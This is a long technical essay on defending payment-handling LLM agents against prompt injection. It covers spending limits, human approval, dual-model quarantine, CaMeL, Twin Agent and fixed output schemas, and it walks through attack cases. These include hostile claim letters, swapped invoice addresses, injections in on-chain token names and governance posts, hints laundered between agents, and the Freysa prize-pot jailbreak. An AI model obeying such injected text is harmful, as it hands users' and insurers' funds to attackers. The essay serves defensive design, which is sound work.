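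The accepted set can be larger than its designer realises. In AESP, an agent may have several spending policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them permits it. The accepted set is therefore the union of what the policies allow. The most permissive policy determines the worst-case loss for a single payment, and adding a stricter policy doesn't reduce that loss.

Checks can also measure the wrong quantity. Wang and Saxena describe an options trade in which the trader sells one contract and buys another that limits the loss if the price falls. Together, the contracts can lose at most $400. If hostile text persuades the agent to drop the protective contract as a drag on returns, the remaining contract can lose $9,900. The agent still expects the price to move in the same direction, so a check on direction would miss the change, and a limit on order size might miss it too.

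Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems by the worst loss their documented order paths could produce. For thirteen, that loss was unbounded. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced some pre-trade limit outside the model, but only four computed a maximum loss and enforced it before entering a trade. These systems trade through brokers, not blockchains. The researchers worked from documentation and public code without attacking anything, so the scores measure exposure, not actual theft. Among academic prototypes, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found no release that enforced a loss limit outside the model.

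The worst-case loss also shows whether a model is only an advisor. If a contract automatically carries out every recommendation within an accepted range, the model makes the decisions in that range. For example, if the contract pays any customer up to $500 whenever the model recommends it, the model decides who gets the money, even if the documentation calls its output a recommendation. Delegating this decision may be sensible, but the insurer should treat up to $500 per customer as under the model's control and should not expect anyone to catch a mistake.

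### Code decides

Code that makes the final decision can stop a bad proposal regardless of why the model made it. In O'Reilly's example, an agent that handles invoices proposes a payment of $1.2 million, and the code rejects it because the limit is $50,000. Comparing the two numbers is easy and avoids the open-ended problem of detecting a disguised instruction. In a small test of wallet agents for *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving assets between blockchains), and an allowlist blocked it.

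Code can only decide questions that someone has turned into rules. It can confirm that a payee is a customer, but no simple comparison can show whether the customer's story is true. For pure judgements like this, O'Reilly's article recommends still using the model but limiting the consequences by making actions reversible where possible and requiring human review above a threshold.

### A person decides

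Human approval is a real check only if the approver can see what the transaction will do. The model's summary isn't reliable evidence of this, because an attacker who controls the model's proposal can also make the model write a reassuring summary. Separate code should decode the transaction and display its effects, including the amount leaving the account, the recipient and any permission to spend more later. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) reports that most ordinary wallets show only a few items, such as a token symbol, an address or an amount, so users see only part of what their signature authorises.

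The approval must also come through a channel the model cannot reach. Agents that operate a computer can click buttons and paste text between programs, so a confirmation box on the same screen may offer no protection. The owner could instead approve on a phone or a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps keys off the computer. If every signature requires a key share held on that device, nobody can complete the transaction without it.

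People check poorly when they have too much to approve. Christodorescu and colleagues note that users may lack the expertise or patience to judge every step. They also describe an attack on the code editor Cursor that worked only if a developer had switched off the confirmation prompts. Requiring approval only above a spending threshold reduces the burden. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests letting AI-connected wallets spend up to $100 a day without approval and asking a person to confirm anything above that, according to *Vitalik Buterin Ditches Cloud AI Over Privacy Fears*. Limits are still needed with human approval, because even a careful approver with a perfect display can believe a false claim letter.

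### The model as one input among several

A contract can also combine the model's output with other evidence and limit how much the output counts. The limit has to apply to the payment, because even a small weight in a formula can decide the result. Suppose an insurer scores claims from 0 to 1, gives 80% of the weight to flight data and 20% to the model, and pays the full claim if the total reaches 0.5. When the flight data score is at least 0.375 but below 0.625, the model alone determines whether the customer gets paid, so an attacker would look for claims in that range. To limit the model's influence on the payment, the insurer could instead use the flight data to set the amount and let the model add at most $100.

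The other evidence must also come from a source the attacker doesn't control. Flight data from an airline meets this condition better than a second document from the claimant.

If a model's answer becomes final unless someone objects, the model is an advisor only when someone does. On UMA, a blockchain protocol for settling factual questions, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer becomes final unless someone disputes it within a set period. Disputes go to a vote of UMA token holders. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%. If a model supplied the proposals and the rate stayed the same, about 98.5% of its answers would become final without a vote.

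### How good is the advice?

The prediction market Polymarket uses UMA to decide who has won bets on real events. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, compared five language models' answers with UMA's final resolutions in 259 disputed markets. They asked the models to search the web and settle each dispute under Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

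| Model | Agreement with UMA | Rated "very stable" across three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

These are respectable results on questions people had already found contentious, and newer models might do better. But a model can agree with UMA and still be wrong. In one market with over $200 million in trading volume, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and traders protested when UMA's voters decided that his dark jacket and trousers didn't count. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that UMA's resolutions can differ from what happened, and that large token holders can influence the votes.

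The agreement rates may also be too high. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but only the prompt enforced this, so a model searching the web could have found the final result.

The study did not test hostile inputs, so it measures the quality of the advice under ordinary conditions, not its security. High stability doesn't show that a model is secure, because a planted web page that fools it once may fool it in all three runs. Even the best model disagreed with UMA in 27 of the 259 markets, and an attacker could concentrate on the markets where a wrong answer pays most.

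A second experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that if models handle easy questions and people handle difficult ones, somebody other than the model should choose which cases go to people. Four models were asked to predict from a market's rules whether the market would end in a dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50%, though the models did not see the later evidence.

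### The insurer takes back the key

The insurer can divide its service into three programs that run on separate machines with separate credentials. The first runs the model, which reads each letter and returns a claim number and an amount. The second, the checking code, finds the claim in the customer database and takes the payee's address from there instead of from the letter. It refuses any amount above $500 and any second payment for the same cancelled flight. The third, the signer, holds the key and signs only what the checking code has approved. The contract accepts payment calls only from the signer.

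The letter with the $100,000 request now fails even if the model follows its instructions completely. Its writer can get at most $500 for one flight, and only if he is already a customer. This protection holds only if the model has no access to the database. If the model processed letters from customers changing their payment addresses, an attacker could replace another customer's address with his own and then make a claim in that customer's name.

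For larger or unusual claims, the insurer can have an employee approve payments on a separate device that displays the payee and amount decoded from the transaction. It can also use flight data to confirm the cancellation, so that the model judges only the customer's expenses. Without that data, the model still decides whether a flight was cancelled. An attacker with 200 insured flights could then claim $500 for each and empty the contract through payments that all follow the rules.

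## How can a model read hostile text without taking orders from it?

The insurer's checks limit the losses a fooled model can cause, but the same model still reads each letter and decides what to pay, so the letter's writer can influence the decision directly. Developers can try to weaken the hostile text before the model reads it. A stronger approach is to have one model read the text and leave the decision to a component that never receives the text.

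### Marking and rewording

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, add markings or reminders, but the deciding model still reads the hostile text. Other tools try to remove the hostile instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) mentions DataFilter, a separately trained model that deletes them and keeps the material the task needs, and sanitizers that repeatedly inspect and rewrite incoming text. These methods generally depend on what a model has learned, so they give no hard guarantee.

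A model that rewrites a letter also has to read it, so an injection in the letter can affect the rewriter too. Willison (2023) warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that one model's output can carry an injection to the next, either unchanged or modified.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker with less information than Nasr and colleagues gave their search program. This attacker learned only whether each injection succeeded, which a thief could find out by watching his own account. A language model used the earlier attempts to infer the likely type of defence and write the next injection. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped all the benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one might resist more of them.

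According to Ma and colleagues, such failures occur because marking and filtering act only on the surface form of the text. Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content than when the user named the action. An insurer therefore takes a larger risk by asking a model to "deal with this letter" than by asking only for the flight number and the expenses.

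### Two models with different powers

Willison's 2023 proposal divides the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads the hostile text and has no tools. The design assumes that this model could start following instructions in the text at any moment. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between the two models.

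Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
2. The controller stores the text and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 exists.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

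If the email contains an order to delete everything in the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The order never reaches the privileged model, which handles only variable names. Willison allows one exception, where the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories and the controller confirms that the answer is one of them.

This isolation rules out many tasks, because a privileged model that cannot read the variables cannot choose its next step based on their contents. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) therefore proposes passing values of restricted types between the models. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of total separation on software repairs, where the untrusted text was the bug report. An ordinary agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, while a system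 that let nothing pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one fixed none.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software and makes the assistant worse to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats the user's own words as safe, so a user who pastes in a stranger's instructions for claiming free tokens gives them directly to the privileged model, which has access to the tools.

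### Patterns for narrow tasks

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six patterns for agents that give up some abilities. This approach suits smart contracts because a contract already offers only a few functions.

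In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result. A contract's model might choose between paying a standard refund, refusing it and referring the case to an employee. Hostile text that the software encounters while carrying out the action cannot reach the model. But if the request itself is hostile, as a claim letter may be, its writer can still get the model to choose the refund.

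The plan-then-execute pattern makes the model commit to a list of actions before it sees any results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss and plans to read the calendar, then email one named address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add another email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. Similarly, a wallet agent could plan to look up a price and then swap 1 ETH for a named token on a named exchange. A token description it reads along the way cannot add a transfer to a stranger, but it can influence any figure the plan left open, such as the lowest price the wallet will accept.

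Context minimization removes text that the model no longer needs. For example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and slips in an instruction to give a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the query results. An insurer could likewise delete a claimant's letter once a model had extracted the claim details. A hostile letter could still produce false details, because the model reads it before the software deletes it.

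The insurer could also borrow from the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model session processes each document. A letter could then mislead the model about the claim it was sent for, but not about other customers' claims.

### A program with labelled data

CaMeL combines planning before reading with a record of where each value came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits them with finding a flaw in his two-model design. If a user asks to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document there without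 detecting the substitution.

In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to fulfil it in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values were derived from which others, so an address that a model extracts from an email still counts as coming from that email.

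Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as short Python functions that examine the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. For example, a policy might permit a password change only if the new password came from the user. The check is deterministic, although a language model wrote the program the interpreter runs.

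### Tracing a false invoice

Consider an invented wallet agent whose owner asks it to pay the invoice in the latest email from her designer. The privileged model might write this program:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="designer")
address = quarantined_model("Find the payment address", email)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
send_payment(address, amount)
```

An attacker has broken into the designer's mailbox and sent an invoice for $800. The invoice lists the attacker's address for payment and tells the agent to send him the rest of the wallet's funds too.

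The first line fetches the email, and the interpreter labels its text as coming from the email. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the text and returns the attacker's address, which inherits the label. The model may also try to follow the order to empty the wallet, but it has no tools and the program has no line for a second transfer. The third line produces $800, also with the email's label. The privileged model wrote the program before the email was fetched, so nothing in the email can add a step.

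The attack now depends on the last line. The owner asked for a payment, so the step is legitimate, but the recipient is wrong. If the policy accepts any recipient, the attacker receives $800. If it requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses the payment because the address came from an email.

That policy would also refuse an honest invoice. Origin labels can't show whether a value is true, so a genuine address and a false one would have the same label if both came from the designer's email. The system could ask the owner to approve the payment, but she would need to check the address against a source other than the email, for example by reading it back to the designer over the phone.

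A better program takes the address from an address book that the owner maintains and uses the email only for the amount. The policy can then allow the payment, and a false address in an invoice has no effect. The attacker could still raise the amount to $8,000, but the money would go to the designer. A dishonest designer could profit from this, so the owner needs a spending limit or an approval step for large invoices. She also has to add new payees through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

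Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data in CaMeL can also determine which existing branch of the program runs, although it cannot create a new one. Suppose the program uses the quarantined model to determine from an email whether the designer has delivered the work, and pays only if the answer is yes. A false statement in the email could then trigger the payment, and a policy that checked only the recipient and amount would allow it because both are trusted.

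### What the guarantee costs

CaMeL has held up well against fixed attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present, while the competing defence completed 59. Hu and colleagues also measured an attack success rate of 0.0% for CaMeL, with 30.9% of tasks completed. In their test, an undefended agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks on it succeeded.

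Both comparisons came from teams presenting rival systems, and both teams changed how CaMeL ran. The *SecureClaw* comparison used an adapted version, while Hu and colleagues cut the privileged model's attempts from ten to three to save computing costs. They say this lowered the completion rate from the original paper's figure of roughly 35%. Even at that rate, CaMeL failed most tasks, although a model that writes better programs should complete more. The attacks did not adapt to CaMeL, so the zero attack success rate is less informative than it looks. The better reason to expect CaMeL to keep out extra actions is that its planner never reads the hostile text.

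Some of the lost tasks fail because the policies block them. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension, CaMeLoT, without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems blocked the same 6 of the 16 banking tasks, but none of the 20 travel-planning tasks was blocked by both. One of CaMeLoT's example rules forbids a money transfer if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source, which would rule out paying most invoices automatically.

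Policies also need people to write and maintain them. The DeepMind team acknowledged this burden and said prompt injection was not fully solved. Stricter policies let fewer false values through but interrupt the owner with more approval requests.

CaMeL checks each policy when the program reaches the relevant tool call, so it may block the third step after carrying out the first two. That could be expensive if the first step is an irreversible transfer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as dynamic typing make a program's information flow hard to analyse in advance. CaMeLoT tries to do some of this analysis before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states, labels uncertain values as untrusted, and checks the possible sequences of steps. If a sequence breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner an example of the failure and prompts it to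 correct the program. It could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depended at least partly on facts available only at runtime.

Planning in advance also becomes harder when the agent doesn't know what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The agents' plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. A wallet that pays known suppliers can manage with short plans, but an agent that explores unfamiliar exchanges may have to plan for every screen, error and price it could encounter, and someone has to trust that every branch is safe.

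### When one agent instructs another

Origin labels can disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies set. An orchestrator received the user's request, a database agent fetched records, and a notification agent could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing job applicants. In text stored in the database, the attackers asked for the information to be sent to an outside email address.

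The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the text as data and followed their original plans. The orchestrator then put the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request, including the attackers' text, as the user's instructions. Its planner added a step to email the outside address. Each agent had followed the rules, but the untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next.

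Multi-CaMeL uses separate channels for instructions and data, so the receiving agent's planner never sees the untrusted values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. The tests ran without security policies, so they measured whether attackers could change the sequence of actions, not whether the system would reject a false payment address.

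A wallet agent's memory creates a similar problem. If the agent saves a summary of a hostile web page and later reads it as its own note, the text is no longer quarantined. Mao and colleagues warn that injected memories persist across sessions and can change an agent's behaviour gradually. The labels therefore need to stay with the text when it is stored, as well as when it passes between agents.

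### Letting a short hint through

Twin Agent relaxes the separation to recover some of the lost usefulness. Its Explore Agent reads the hostile material but cannot take privileged actions, and its Safe Agent acts without seeing that material. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done and may send it a short hint about what to do next. The experiments limited hints to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, and a detector blocked any that looked like injections.

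Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent this way because they had found that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long messages. A short hint can identify the file that contains a bug, but it leaves an attacker little room to persuade the Safe Agent to do something harmful. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, about twice CaMeL's rate in the same comparison, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. But Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, caution against directly comparing results for defences at different layers, and unlike Twin Agent, CaMeL provides a guarantee about actions.

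Hu and colleagues also tried an attack designed for Twin Agent. They used an automated search to write harmful hints, then added instructions to bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy them. In a separate test, the agent copied them every time. Harmful hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of 232 full repair tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks succeeded. This suggests that chance played a part, though an attacker can also try more than once.

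Those attacks tried to make the agent delete or write files. A false payment address might be easier to get through because an Ethereum address is only 42 characters long. It would fit in a hint without any persuasive language, and a detector that looks for suspicious commands might not flag it. Like CaMeL, Twin Agent would need a separate check on the recipient.

### Text on the chain

On-chain text should be quarantined too, because a valid signature doesn't make it trustworthy. Mao and colleagues write that attackers can hide injections in token names, contract descriptions, transaction memos and the Ethereum Name Service, which gives addresses readable names.

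In 20 trial runs for *Proof-Gated Signing*, six of the ten tasks contained injections, including a request for ownership of a contract in a governance post and a demand for a fee in a tool output. In the task with the fee, Claude Opus 5.5 made the requested swap without paying, while Claude Haiku declined the whole task. By its own report, Haiku tried to follow the governance post. The transfer would have failed on the chain anyway, but this shows that a model can mistake a governance post for an order.

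Wallet software often puts untrusted text next to the model's instructions. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a system that traded with real capital, in which each production prompt combined fixed instructions with on-chain settings, market data, token balances, strategy records and recent memory. If the market data in such a prompt included a hostile token name, the model making the decisions would read it together with its instructions.

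The blockchain does make origin labels easier to assign, since it records which account or contract produced each item.

| On-chain material | Who controls it | How a wallet agent could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Token name or description | The token's creator | Quarantine it |
| Transaction memo | The sender | Quarantine it unless the owner sent it |
| Event log | The contract that emitted it | Accept specified values from known contracts, and quarantine any text |
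| Governance post | Its author | Quarantine it, and use code to decode the proposed transaction |
| Wallet setting | The owner, if only the owner can change it | Treat it as trusted |

Numbers need labels too. A token's creator can write a contract that reports any balance, and any contract can emit a log of a payment that never happened. A model that reads only the number will not receive an order, but it may still act on false data.

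A governance assistant can use the same separation. The quarantined model summarises a proposal for members, while ordinary code decodes what the proposed transaction would do. If the proposal's text describes a website change but the transaction transfers ownership of the treasury, the summary may repeat the false description. Members would still see the transfer in the decoded transaction. A model with the power to vote should receive the decoded transaction and the members' instructions, but not the proposal's text or its summary.

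### The insurer separates reading from deciding

The insurer can replace its single model with a reader and a decider. The reader receives one letter in a fresh session, without tools or access to other claims. It returns the claim number, flight number, date and total expenses. The decider receives only those details and the insurer's own records. For simple claims, the decider can be ordinary code, but the insurer might use a second model to judge whether the expenses were reasonable for the delay.

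Suppose a letter says that the insurer has suspended its rules this month and must approve every claim. This may mislead the model that reads the letter, but the model that decides the claim never sees the sentence. The letter's writer can still get the reading model to report $500 in expenses for a $90 hotel room. Separating the models keeps the letter's text from the deciding model, but it doesn't verify the facts that model receives.

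Origin rules can protect the most important facts. The payee's address already comes from the customer database. If the insurer also requires flight data to confirm every cancellation, the letter supplies only the expenses. An attacker with 200 insured flights can no longer collect $500 for each by claiming that the airline cancelled them all. If the airline cancelled only three, he could still invent expenses for those and collect at most $1,500.

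This protection depends on what the insurer lets the reader pass to the decider. If the insurer adds a field for the customer's explanation, the reader can copy the hostile paragraph into that field, and a model acting as the decider will then read the attacker's words.

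## What does a fixed output format stop, and what gets through it?

A schema fixes the fields, types and values an output may contain. If the insurer's schema leaves out the explanation field and allows only numbers and a few listed words, the reader cannot pass a hostile paragraph from the letter to the decider, even if the letter has fooled it. The reader can still fill the permitted fields with false values.

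### Asking, constraining and rejecting

The weakest way to enforce a schema is to describe it in the prompt. Models often comply, but an attacker can write a letter that tells them to output something else, and small models make mistakes even without an attacker. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked models with fewer than 3 billion parameters for answers in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. Only 61.5% of the outputs matched the required schema.

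Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the new probability of an allowed token s as

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z,

where P(s) is the model's original probability for s and Z is the total original probability of all allowed tokens. Suppose a field allows only REFUSE, REFER and PAY, each a single token. The model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 goes to other text, such as a wallet address. Z is then 0.6, and the three words end up with probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The address can no longer appear. But rescaling keeps the model's preferences among the allowed words, so if the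 letter made PAY the favourite, it remains the favourite.

A parser is ordinary code that reads the finished output and rejects anything that doesn't match the schema. The insurer needs one even with constrained decoding, which usually runs on the model supplier's machines. If a programmer forgets to switch the constraint on, the parser will catch any invalid outputs.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that anyone who can write the schema can steer the model, so the developer must write it and keep outsiders from changing it. An insurer that built its list of allowed values from words in the claim letters would give claimants some control over the model.

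### Does a schema make the answers worse?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with and without a required format. The six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, became less accurate on average at maths, science and logic. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for constrained decoding, where software enforces the format. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, although one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when software enforced formats other than JSON.

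Nguyen and colleagues argue that enforcing a format does no harm in a fair comparison. When they kept the prompt and the required format the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output. They also prove that constrained decoding can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer, because it divides by Z at each token and Z is never more than 1. This condition matters to the insurer because the right response to a confusing claim is to ask an employee, and without REFER the schema would permit only PAY and REFUSE.

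In Ray's test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when software enforced the same format. Every output was valid in both conditions. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the meeting's length wrong, which suggests a problem with that combination of model, schema and software. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found that a structured prompt can be harmless for a strong model and severely harmful for a weaker one. An insurer should therefore measure errors with its own model and schema before relying on either result.

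Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before it produced the formatted answer. If a letter is hostile, this reasoning may contain a copy of the injection, but the insurer's software can delete the reasoning and pass on only the fixed fields.

### Valid but false

One of Ray's requests was for a 30-minute meeting with someone called Leo. The model returned the right date, time, attendee and topic, but gave the length as 180 minutes. A parser would accept 180 because it is a valid number of minutes. The entry was syntactically valid, meaning it had the required form, but not semantically valid, because the length was wrong.

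An operator who counts only parsing errors can think a system is improving when it is getting worse. In Ray's main test, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of all outputs that were valid but wrong also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%. The test used small models that mostly failed the tasks anyway, so the results are weak evidence about how a strong model would perform.

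A schema can also limit values to a sensible range. For a set of competition maths problems, Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers to whole numbers from 0 to 999. In their tests, restricting output to possible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. An insurer could restrict an amount to between $0 and $500.

The smart contract has to test the range again. The transaction it receives doesn't show whether anyone checked the values against a schema, and the values may have changed after the parser checked them. For example, if a dollar-backed token is measured in millionths of a dollar, $500 becomes 500,000,000 units, and a conversion mistake could add three zeros. A "require" statement that checks the range would revert that payment, but not a $500 payment to someone whose flight left on time, because $500 is within the range.

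### The insurer's schema, field by field

The insurer gives the deciding model three fields to fill in:

```
claim_number   whole number from 1 to 999999
decision       REFUSE, REFER or PAY
reason_code    whole number from 1 to 8
```

Each reason code stands for a standard sentence, such as "the airline did not cancel this flight". The checking code takes the payee from the customer database and the amount from the policy, which now pays a fixed benefit of at most $500. A fixed benefit matches the customer's costs less closely than a refund would, but the letter's writer can no longer inflate the payment by inventing expenses. An employee can handle unusual costs after a REFER decision. The checking code also uses the login to identify the customer who sent the letter, and rejects a claim number that belongs to anyone else. Without that check, a hostile letter could get another customer's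 claim refused.

A looser schema might also let the model write a recipient address, an amount and a note. The table shows the worst-case loss from one letter if the contract checks only that it has enough money.

| Fields the model fills in | Most that one letter could take |
|---|---|
| Claim number, decision, reason code | $500, to the customer's stored address |
| The same fields and an address | $500, to any address |
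| The same fields and an amount | $100,000, to the customer's stored address |
| The same fields, an address and an amount | $100,000, to any address |

The address field lets a thief who has broken into a customer's account direct the benefit to himself. It also lets a dishonest customer use an address that the insurer can't connect with him. The schema can require "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal digits, but the thief's address has that form too.

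Including an amount field in the model's output raises the possible loss from the $500 benefit to the contract's whole balance. A spending limit in the contract would reduce that loss, but only if the insurer set it correctly. Without an amount field, a manipulated model's output can't request more than the benefit.

The note doesn't change the maximum payment in the table, because the contract ignores text, but the attacker can use it to address whoever reads the claim next. A note claiming that a colleague had already confirmed the customer's identity by phone might persuade an employee to approve a referred claim. The note could also contain instructions for another model that later summarises the week's claims.

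### A number in place of an address

Some customers may have several stored payout addresses and use the letter to say which one they want. The model still doesn't need to write an address. The code numbers the customer's stored addresses, the model returns a number, and the code looks up the corresponding address. An attacker can then choose only among addresses the customer had already registered. This also protects against accidental errors. A model that copies a 42-character address can get one character wrong, but a wrong number leads to another of the customer's own addresses or to no address.

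The list must contain only addresses belonging to that customer. If it included every customer's addresses, an attacker with his own policy could get the model to return the number of his address for someone else's claim. The code also has to create the list before the model reads the letter and keep it unchanged until payment. Otherwise, a newly added address might become number 2 after the model had chosen the old number 2.

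### Types that cannot hold a sentence

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* applies the same idea to agents more generally. The quarantined model sends the privileged model a "handoff" that may contain only four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. A handoff can combine several of these values, but arrays must be short. As in the original two-model design, the privileged model can also use stored text without reading it.

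The researchers built three agents and compared each with an undefended version. They tested the shopping agent on 500 requests in a simulated online shop. An attacker tried to stop the agent from buying the right product by adding instructions to one of the product's reviews. In the defended version, the quarantined model gave each review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product and another for its relevance. The privileged model received the median scores and the number of reviews.

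The second agent arranged meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker, posing as the other participant, asked for details of the user's calendar. The quarantined model turned the attacker's emails into a list of permitted time slots, so the privileged model never received the request.

The third agent had to fix 180 bugs described in public bug reports. The attacker had added text to the reports telling the agent to create an unrelated file. The handoff gave the type of bug, the likely difficulty of the fix, and the suspicious parts of the code by file number and line number. Before each run, the developers' code matched every file number to a file name, much as the insurer's code matches numbers to payees. Another model wrote three plans from the handoff. A quarantined judge, which could read the bug report, compared the plans and returned only the number of the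 best one.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The attacks were fixed texts, so the zeros alone don't prove much. It is stronger evidence that none of the permitted types can hold a sentence. The defence didn't measurably reduce the performance of the shopping and scheduling agents, because a few numbers or time slots contained almost everything they needed. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which the researchers attribute to the importance of natural language in bug reports. Its 45.0% success rate was still far above the zero that Hu and colleagues measured on a similar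 set of bugs when nothing could pass between the models.

This method suits tasks whose relevant facts the developer can list in advance. It doesn't work for an agent that has to act on an explanation nobody anticipated or learn an unfamiliar procedure from a web page. Finding a good schema can be hard, and the schema for bug fixing took considerable testing. Running at least two models also adds cost.

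False information can still get through a fixed output format, though the researchers exclude it from their definition of prompt injection. A seller could post enough fake reviews to move the median score, or a false bug report could send the agent to code that has no bug. Willison describes using the map-reduce pattern to collect invoices, where each file's reader returns only true or false for whether the file is relevant. A hostile file can't send a message to the next step, but it can cause its reader to mark it as relevant.

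### Text in unexpected places

Text can fit into fields that seem to have no room for it. If the claim number is a string instead of a whole number, the reader can put a sentence there. A long array of numbers can also encode a sentence (73, 103, 110, 111, 114, 101 is "Ignore" in ASCII), so the researchers keep arrays short. Their general definition sets no limit on the size of a whole number, and one with 300 digits could encode about 120 characters. The next model would probably not decode the number and obey it, but a range limit removes the possibility with no drawback.

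A length limit on free text gives weaker protection than a fixed output format. When Hu and colleagues raised the limit on their agent's hints from 50 to 200 characters, the agent fixed more bugs, but attacks also succeeded more often.

### One word can be enough

Freysa, the model that guarded a prize pot, could only approve or reject a transfer. The winning message persuaded it to approve one that released the whole pot. Constrained decoding would not have prevented this, and a parser would have accepted the answer. The number of possible outputs matters much less than the largest loss any one of them can cause. The insurer's PAY is safer than Freysa's approval because it releases one benefit to a stored address, but it can still be the wrong decision.

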